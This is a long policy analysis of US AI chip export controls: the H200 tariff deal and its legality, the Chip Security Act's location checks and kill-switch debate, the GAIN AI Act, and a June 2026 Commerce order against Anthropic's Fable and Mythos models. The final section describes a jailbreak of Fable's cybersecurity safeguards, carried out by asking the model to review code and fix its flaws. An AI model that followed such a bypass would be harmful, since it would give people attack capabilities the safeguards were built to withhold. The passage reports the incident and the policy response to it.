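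One was the BIS rule that moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It doesn't mention any payment. The other was a presidential proclamation, published as the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, and its reasoning doesn't mention sales to China. The charge appears only when someone follows a chip through both:

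1. TSMC makes an H200 in Taiwan. Nvidia could ship it straight to Shanghai, but BIS would presume denial.
2. Nvidia therefore ships it to the United States and pays the tariff when it arrives.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample from the batch.
4. Nvidia exports the chip to China under its licence.

Importers will probably pay nothing on chips that stay in the United States. Trump exempted chips for American data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and government, plus any other use that the Commerce Secretary thinks will strengthen the domestic supply chain. The Congressional Research Service couldn't tell whether importers would have to pay on any chips for domestic use.

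Importers can often reclaim duty on goods that they send abroad again (a refund called drawback). Trump's proclamation rules this out, but his earlier tariffs on steel did too, so the exclusion doesn't prove much. The BIS rule is more interesting because it requires the laboratory to do its testing in the "customs territory" of the United States. American law treats foreign trade zones, which are secure sites inside the country, as outside that territory for tariff purposes, and companies can usually bring goods into them and send them abroad again without paying duty. A laboratory in such a zone could test an H200 just as well. "Customs territory" may be only a formal way of saying "on American soil", but the requirement also blocks the most obvious way to avoid the tariff.

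Testing has some security value, because it could catch a chip more powerful than the licence allows. That doesn't clearly explain why the laboratory has to be in America when TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. According to a media report cited by the Congressional Research Service, it is "widely accepted" that the reason is to let the government collect its 25%.

### What the January rule lets through

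The H200's TPP of about 15,800 is well below the rule's limit of 21,000. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 based on the company's rated speed, less than 1% below the limit. The rule names both chips as examples, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit the products that companies wanted to sell.

The cap on volume is looser than it sounds because it counts past American sales as well as current ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's detailed text lets a company export to China up to half the computing power it has shipped to American users of the same chip since the chip first went on sale. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States over the years, it could send 500,000 to China, even if Americans had since stopped buying them. The cap is therefore loosest for old products, which fits a policy of selling China last year's chips.

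Some of the other conditions are strict on paper. Buyers have to describe the physical security of their data centres. If a buyer rents out its chips, both it and its customers need BIS's approval to share the weights of any model trained on them with anyone not named in the licence application. Taken literally, this would stop Chinese developers, who commonly publish open-weight models, from doing so with models trained on rented H200s. BIS reserves the right to check what applicants tell it by "any methods it deems appropriate", but it doesn't explain how it would do so inside China.

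### What the tariff costs

A tariff applies to the value of goods when they enter the country, which may be well below the price the final customer pays. Suppose Nvidia sells 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company for $30,000 each. This price and the import values in the table are assumptions.

| Import value per chip | Duty per chip | Duty on 1,000 chips | Duty as a share of the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
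| $30,000 | $7,500 | $7.5 million | 25% |
| $20,000 | $5,000 | $5 million | 16.7% |
| $7,500 | $1,875 | $1.9 million | 6.3% |

The bottom row shows roughly what would happen if Nvidia could declare a value close to its own costs, which it reports as about a quarter of its revenue (Nvidia, 2026). Customs rules may not allow a value that low, but a 25% tariff can still easily bring in less than the 25% of sales that people thought Trump was promising.

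China doesn't pay the tariff either. Nvidia says it hasn't been able to pass any of it on to customers and doesn't expect to, so the cost falls on an American company and its shareholders.

### The ban on licence fees

In the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), Congress said that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. Dong, a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues that a percentage of sales is plainly a fee. On this view, the administration has only moved collection of the fee from the licensing office to customs.

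The Congressional Research Service doesn't take a side, but it finds some support for this in the words "in connection with", which arguably cover a fee charged under a different law as well as one charged under ECRA. Defenders can reply that the tariff and the licence requirement don't cover exactly the same chips. A chip made in an American factory and sold to China would need a licence but not be subject to the tariff, while some chips imported for use in the United States might be subject to the tariff but need no licence. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision that interprets the ban.

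The critics seem to have the better argument. The mismatch makes little practical difference as long as TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Trump announced the permission and the payment as one deal. The 15% arrangement looks even weaker, because it wasn't based on a tariff.

Getting a court to decide is harder, because Congress exempted BIS from the usual lawsuits over agency decisions. Dong says judges can still intervene when an agency breaks a clear and specific command, and that the fee ban is such a command. Two earlier challenges to BIS failed to identify one.

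### The Export Clause

The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court has read this broadly, striking down taxes on export bills of lading (the shipping documents that travel with a cargo) and on marine insurance for export voyages, because both burdened the act of exporting. But it allowed an income tax on a company that mostly exported, because every company paid that tax.

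Defenders of the H200 charge can point out that the government collects it when a chip enters the United States, whether or not the chip is later exported. Opponents answer that these chips enter only because BIS requires them to, and that almost no other importers pay the charge. If so, it is a tax on goods already on their way abroad.

The government may charge exporters for a service, such as an inspection, if the charge roughly matches their use of it. The tariff looks hard to defend on those grounds, because it is three times as high on a $30,000 chip as on a $10,000 one, though testing the more expensive chip costs no more. The administration also doesn't appear to have called the tariff a service charge.

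The H20 arrangement was less vulnerable to an Export Clause challenge. Those chips would have gone from Taiwan to China without entering the United States, and some courts have suggested that the clause protects only goods leaving the United States. Bringing the H200 through America let the government collect a tariff but made the constitutional objection much stronger. Congress could fix the other two legal problems by changing its own statutes, but it can't authorise a tax on exports.

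### Whether the tariff adjusts imports

The proclamation relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Secretary finds that they threaten national security. The Supreme Court accepted in 1976 that the president can do so by charging money. In February 2026 it ruled that a law on economic emergencies doesn't authorise tariffs, and contrasted that law with Section 232, which does.

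The president can put tariffs on chips, but it is disputed whether this tariff does what the law allows. Commerce found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs and depends too heavily on foreign suppliers. A tariff on chips for American data centres might reduce that dependence, but Trump exempted those chips. The tariff instead falls on chips passing through the country on their way to China, which don't make Americans dependent on foreign suppliers. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the administration could be accused of "adjusting imports to impose tariffs."

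The timing doesn't help the government's case. Commerce delivered its findings to Trump on 22 December, two weeks after he had announced the 25 per cent charge, and apparently hadn't published them by late March.

One reasonable defence of the tariff is that a company could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States, which would build up the industry that Commerce is worried about. Trump also presented the tariff as a first step, with broader chip tariffs to follow after trade negotiations. Courts have traditionally given presidents some discretion under this law, although a 2024 Supreme Court decision on agencies' powers may have reduced it. Still, a company would have little reason to build an American factory to make an ageing chip for China when the Chinese government doesn't want it.

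If Section 232 doesn't cover the charge, Dong argues, it is simply a tax that Congress never passed, and only Congress can tax.

### Why hardly anyone wants to sue

Nvidia pays the tariff, so it would be the natural plaintiff. But if it won, officials could refuse the licences. Nvidia is better off keeping most of the revenue from a sale than losing the sale, and it also needs BIS's goodwill for its exports to the Gulf.

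Dong thinks many others could sue, including Huawei, which now faces a stronger competitor at home; cloud companies such as Oracle, which rent computing power to Chinese firms; American AI developers whose Chinese rivals would get better chips; and companies such as Apple that compete with Nvidia for space in TSMC's factories. Trump's remarks suggest he wouldn't have granted the licences without the payment, so anyone harmed by the licences could attribute that harm to the payment.

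This is ingenious, but a court might strike down the charge and leave the licences in place, in which case Oracle would face just as much competition as before. Most of these companies also depend on Washington in other ways. In July, for example, BIS named Oracle among the approved buyers of licence-free chips in the United Arab Emirates.

People harmed by the charge itself would have a simpler case. Dong mentions Chinese buyers, but they want the chips and, if Nvidia is right that it can't pass the tariff on, they aren't paying it. California may have a better case, because the tariff reduces Nvidia's taxable profit there, though the sums would be small. If a tenth of Nvidia's sales counted as Californian, $100 million of duty would cost the state about $900,000 at its 8.84% tax rate.

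In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service mentioned one lawsuit, which two Nvidia shareholders had filed in Delaware that January. They cited the fee ban, but were asking to see company records rather than to end the arrangement. The Service noted that if nobody with the right to sue does so, the limits on such deals will in practice depend on how Congress responds.

### The security case for selling

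The administration said the sales would make the United States safer. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler said that controls should change with technology and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

This argument has some merit. The H200 is no longer close to Nvidia's best chip, and selling it may keep Chinese companies from switching to Huawei, as officials also said of chip sales to the Gulf. If BIS enforces its conditions, China will get useful but older chips, while American buyers will still get new ones first.

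The H200 has more than three times the TPP at which controls begin, and Chinese alternatives still can't match it. In 2022 BIS doubted that anyone could know who in China would end up using a chip, but its 2026 rule relies on Chinese buyers to screen their own customers and doesn't explain why their screening is now reliable. It is also odd that BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the same chip for a data centre in Singapore, where American officials could inspect it more easily.

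The arguments for selling the H200 don't justify taking a share of the revenue. A payment to the Treasury is unnecessary if the sale is safe and doesn't reduce the danger if it isn't. An economist might defend a charge as a way to discourage risky exports, but then it should rise with the risk from each buyer, whereas this one depends on the chip's price.

Critics worry most that the revenue could bias the government's licensing decisions. The government collects the 25 per cent charge only if it approves a licence, so the department responsible for refusing risky exports now has a financial reason to approve them. More powerful chips usually cost more, so this incentive is strongest where the security question is hardest. Dong concludes that officials should decide licences on the merits of the export, without considering revenue.

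The amounts have been too small to matter to the federal budget, and licensing officers at BIS are unlikely to think about them, but a president who likes to announce that the country is getting paid may think about them a good deal. Even if the money never changes a decision, outsiders can no longer be sure that it doesn't.

### Beijing holds up the chips

The plan assumed that China would want as many H200s as it could get. Chinese companies did, but their government was trying to reduce its dependence on American technology. According to the law firm Covington (2026), officials reportedly told several companies in January, just before the BIS rule came out, that they would approve H200 imports only in special cases such as university research. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) quotes David Sacks as saying that China was "rejecting" the chip.

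The United States granted Nvidia its first H200 licence in February, for small amounts, and by May it had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia still shipped few of the chips. It took a $0.4 billion charge for H200s it no longer expected to sell, and in the quarter to 26 July its H200 shipments to China came to under $900 million, less than 1% of its data-centre revenue.

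Beijing then relented a little. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for running models. This is a sensible way to benefit from Nvidia's chips without coming to rely on them, and it weakens the American argument that selling the H200 will keep China dependent. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

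Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. This was only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia announced for the quarter. Based on the top and bottom rows of the table above, the tariff on those sales would have been between $150 million and $600 million. Even the higher figure is about a twentieth of Nvidia's income tax bill for the previous quarter.

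On 17 November Kress, by then the interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had none in its forecast. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Their combined computing power is twelve times the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year quota for a country. Under the volume cap, Nvidia could export that many only if it had shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American users.

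The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Its licensed sales in the six months to October were less than $3.3 billion, which would be less than $5,500 per chip. A year earlier, an H200 server in China cost between $35,000 and $40,000 per chip. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of these chips as sold, or the sources may have overestimated the number.

Chinese companies still want the chips. By the end of October, sellers on China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Some H200s have reached the mainland through intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a list price of over $35 billion. These weaker chips comply with the export rules, so Nvidia presumably doesn't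 have to bring them through an American laboratory or pay the 25% charge.

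## Bills to verify chip location and give US buyers priority

The 25 per cent charge and the conditions attached to it apply only to chips that companies export legally. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of them were H100s, that would be about nine times the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year quota for a country.

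BIS can read an exporter's paperwork, but it has no routine way of knowing where a server is a year after the sale. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass this month, would require companies to check where their chips are. Its main purpose is to keep chips from restricted buyers. An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers priority for chips. It was industrial policy on its face, though it might also have kept many chips out of China.

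### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the bill in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group. Lawmakers have since rewritten it several times. The details below come from Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House defence bill on 28 June.

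Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip that leaves the United States or changes hands abroad. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to an arms-embargoed country, such as China, or to any other country that Commerce names. Gaming chips and chips inside the United States would be exempt.

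This sounds like a tracker in every chip, but the definition is much broader. Any of these could count:

- inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce considers reliable
- a software check in which the chip answers a message from a trusted server
- some other method that Commerce finds convincing

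Commerce would choose among them and decide by regulation which companies must do the checking, though companies that only manufacture chips for others, such as TSMC, would be exempt. The second option favours American cloud companies. Microsoft could vouch for its own chips in Malaysia if it kept them under secure control, while a Malaysian company would first need Commerce to declare it reliable. As in the Gulf deals, this preference may serve security as well as business.

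If the bill became law in December 2026, the main deadlines would be:

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | Commerce recommends methods to Congress |
| September 2027 | Commerce proposes a rule |
| December 2027 | The final rule requires the first checks |
| December 2028 | Commerce finishes the first yearly review of stronger methods |
| December 2030 | Commerce's time to require the stronger methods from that review runs out |

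Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds this far too slow. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require the first checks. Rehman, who supports the bill and disclaims legal expertise, also points out that it calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones. This is a weakness because a company that had sold its servers to a smuggler could borrow others before the inspectors arrived.

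The reporting duty has also weakened. In the version a House committee approved in March 2026, companies would have had to tell BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when they found signs of tampering. Under the June text, Commerce's rule "may include" such a duty. Without one, a company could notice that a thousand of its chips had stopped responding and not report it.

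In the later reviews, officials would study ways to prevent tampering and "any other method" of stopping unauthorised use of the chips. They would have to estimate what each method costs, whether it slows the chip or creates new security holes, and how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat it at scale. Commerce could then require any of these methods, but wouldn't have to.

Commerce could also waive the requirements if they were hurting American competitiveness and national security, and if its other export powers had failed to address a large enough supply of foreign chips without such checks. It would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days before issuing a waiver. This analysis would be hard to write now because Chinese chipmakers produce so few chips.

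The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would need ten more BIS employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Ten people are too few to inspect the world's data centres, so companies would have to do most of the location checks.

### From a House committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from Bill Huizenga's office. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case had made the bill more urgent.

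Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Senator Banks's office reported in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) that a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. China promptly objected, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

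The full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the three chip bills to the final package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Negotiators were then about to release the combined text. The Chip Security Act therefore has a better chance of becoming law than at any time since its introduction.

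The two related bills would limit what officials can bargain with, because a president can't trade away a ban that only Congress can lift. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling China its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, would leave Commerce with a good deal of discretion.

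### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply from a chip proves that the chip is nearby. A basic check has three steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and verifies the signature.

The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance, and the secret key shows that this particular chip replied. The signal has to travel both ways, so the greatest possible distance is

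distance = speed × time ÷ 2

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the server. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because radio signals travel nearly that fast. This raises the limit to 1,500 km.

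A slow reply may mean that the chip is in China, but a congested network can also delay a reply from a chip nearby. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is in an allowed location but can't prove a violation, so someone has to follow up the doubtful cases.

How useful this is depends on geography. Singapore is almost 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. If a chip answers a Singapore server within 12 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,800 km away and can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from the server, should easily answer in that time. The check is much harder in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need an answer in less than a millisecond to rule China out, which leaves almost no time for the chip to sign the number or for any detour in the cable route.

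Inspectors can narrow down the location with several servers, since the chip must be within range of every server that gets a quick reply. A smuggler can't fake a quick reply by having a computer near the server pass messages on to China, because the relay adds time. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could put the key in a computer near the server and send the chip anywhere. A smuggler could also keep the chip off the internet so that it never answered, and BIS would learn of this only if someone reported it.

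Even a perfect location check wouldn't show who is using a chip, so it wouldn't stop a company in Shanghai from renting one in Malaysia. Officials and lawmakers are trying to address this problem separately.

Companies have given mixed accounts of whether tracking chips is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed the account.

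Nvidia's products suggest that Foster is broadly right. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country they are in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, so that the US government could audit where the chips were. Software that a data centre's owner installs is probably easier to fool than a check built into the chip's firmware, but Nvidia plainly thinks it can locate chips well enough for an audit.

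### Kill switches

Checking a chip's location does not affect how the chip works. A geofence, however, would disable it outside an approved area, and a kill switch would let someone disable it remotely.

The Chinese government treated tracking chips and disabling them as parts of the same threat. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, and claims that Nvidia could already locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors. The company had announced two weeks earlier that it would get licences to sell the H20 in China again.

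The regulator may have been looking for a pretext, since Beijing already wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But the H20 hadn't changed, and a bill that hadn't yet reached a committee vote gave Beijing an argument against an American product.

A few days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post opposing backdoors and kill switches. Reber argued that hackers could discover and use any hidden way to disable a chip, and compared the idea to the Clipper chip of the 1990s. He did not object to software that owners choose to install and control, like the feature that finds a lost phone.

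This is a strong argument against kill switches. Hospitals and banks use these chips, and an enemy who stole the shutdown command could stop many of them at once. The argument is much weaker against a location check, which gives no one control of the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that required location checks would create weaknesses too. That is possible, since any new code may have bugs, but the risk depends on how engineers write it. Inspections avoid this risk because they add no code to the chip.

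Turning a location check into a geofence can take little technical work. Once a chip's firmware has to prove its location regularly, an engineer could write an update that stops the chip when the proof fails. Huizenga's text addresses this risk only in part. It says that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or any change to the hardware, but it doesn't prohibit Commerce from requiring them, and it leaves Commerce's other powers unchanged.

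### Would tracking lead to looser rules?

Supporters say the bill would help honest buyers. An August 2025 version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), states that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. The logic is sound, because when BIS can't tell an honest Malaysian buyer from a smuggler, it has to restrict both. If it could see where the chips were, it could leave the honest buyer alone.

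The bill doesn't promise this, however. Commerce would only have to include in its reports any recommendations it had for relaxing the rules, and it could make none. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to increase the number of licences that BIS refuses, though it thinks few people would be affected. Countries that accept tracking in the hope of easier access would depend on officials choosing to grant it.

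Critics fear that the government would keep the tracking system after the smuggling problem had passed and find new uses for it. Here is how the main fears compare with Huizenga's text:

| Fear | What the June 2026 text provides |
|---|---|
| Officials could switch off a foreign buyer's chips | It neither orders nor forbids a kill switch |
| Washington would know where every exported chip is and who uses it | Commerce may keep such a record |
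| Officials could offer lighter checks as a favour | Commerce may vary the checks by region and company, and may take foreign policy into account |
| The system would outlast its purpose | The checks have no expiry date |

The third fear deserves more attention than it gets. Officials wouldn't need a kill switch to put pressure on a buyer. They could demand costly inspections from companies in one country and accept a signed statement from companies in another, then offer to change this during trade talks. The bill ties such differences to national security and the risk of diversion as well as foreign policy, which gives an objector a basis for challenging them. But it also extends BIS's exemption from the usual lawsuits to these decisions, so the objector might not be able to bring that challenge in court.

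The May 2025 text of the bill, on congress.wiki, would have let Commerce add further mechanisms to serve "any national security or foreign policy objective", which covers almost anything. In the June 2026 text, Congress replaced this with a list of narrower aims, mainly complying with export law and catching smugglers, but also American technology leadership. Lawmakers could reduce the remaining risk by prohibiting kill switches and giving the checks an expiry date.

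Some supporters already have other uses in mind. Rehman wants the record of chip locations to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future AI treaty. That may be a very good use, but a buyer in Warsaw or Riyadh who was told the record was for catching smugglers might object.

The stated reasons for the bill are also a little mixed. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was meant to keep chips from the Chinese military but was also "about winning the AI Arms Race." Even so, the bill responds to well-documented smuggling, and a buyer can satisfy it by showing where the chips are, without anyone having to invest in Texas or resume shipments of magnets.

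### The GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before getting a licence to sell them to China and other "countries of concern". An early version also declared a policy of restricting exports to foreign buyers in general while American buyers were still waiting. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, led the effort, with support from Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats. The Senate included the bill in the defence package it passed in October 2025.

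Giving US buyers priority was industrial policy because it made exports depend on whether American companies wanted the chips, rather than on what the foreign buyer would do with them. Low US demand does not reduce the security risk of exporting a chip to China.

In practice, the bill might still have denied chips to China. American cloud companies were buying almost every advanced chip they could get, so a rule that put them first could have left few for Chinese buyers. Banks and Warren both wanted to limit China's access, and an appeal to "Americans first" may have won votes more easily than another technical threshold.

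Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, according to the Wall Street Journal. They are among Nvidia's largest customers and would have had priority for its chips. Nvidia opposed the bill, saying that it never made American customers wait in order to serve others and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that didn't exist. If Nvidia never made American customers wait, it should have found the requirement fairly easy to meet. It could reasonably object to the paperwork and delay, but those seem too minor to explain how hard it fought. Banks said at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop the bill.

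The White House took Nvidia's side, and negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill in December 2025. That same month, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

Part of the idea survived in BIS's January 2026 conditions for selling the H200 to China, which protect American orders and cap export volume. These give American buyers some of the priority Banks wanted, but not the right to be offered the chips first. BIS can also change or drop the conditions without Congress, which it could not have done with the GAIN AI Act's requirements.

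## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, while Congress was still working on the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department used an export control to cut foreigners off from two AI models. The order covered people who typed questions to the models over the internet, even if no chips or software changed hands. Until then, officials had used export controls on AI almost entirely to restrict chips. Commerce officials apparently worried that the models could help people break into computer systems, so this case comes closer to AI safety than any of the chip rules do.

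### Eighteen days

In April, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, gave a few organisations access to Mythos. It thought a wide release too risky because the model was so good at finding security flaws. On 9 June it released two new versions built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for trusted partners who would use it to defend computer systems.

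Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, according to Fortune (2026).

The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official described hours of talks early on 12 June. A source at Anthropic said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down but no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that deadline.

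The order was an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This covered foreigners in the United States without permanent residence, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

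On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

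Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

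The second ground is much narrower than the order. A risk that Russian military intelligence will use Fable doesn't obviously justify cutting off an accountant in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that basis unprecedented.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that officials might have been trying to control:

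| What officials might control | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign employees | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Users who obtain such answers | The letter named the models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had long said that remote use of software is not an export |

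The Biden administration's short-lived control on model weights would not have helped, since it let foreigners use a model over the internet. BIS had also said in three opinions, published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that most of its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

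To cover foreigners inside the United States, the government needed the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic released neither, because users see the model's answers but never its weights or code. BIS decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

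The government's best reply is probably that foreign users could distill the models, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, but the deemed export rule still doesn't cover giving a foreigner the program. This seems to be the right reading of the current rules. Distillation is a real worry, but it would justify limiting mass querying rather than banning every foreign user.

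The theory about dangerous answers is more promising for the government. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. But Lutnick would have had to say which answers and which controlled items he meant.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

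### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too.

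These are a company's tests of its own product. But if they are accurate, the order did little to deny anyone the capability, since a foreign hacker could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of Commerce that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the government, because the original safeguards had supposedly made the order necessary.

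There is still a reasonable argument for acting quickly. An earlier version of Mythos had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Officials who learned of a small hole in those safeguards couldn't know within a day whether there was a larger one. That would support a short pause while experts checked, though not necessarily one of more than two weeks.

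Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

Nobody outside the government could tell what standard Fable had failed. Anthropic said no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule against any jailbreak would stop all new releases. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard, and what would persuade the department to lift the order.

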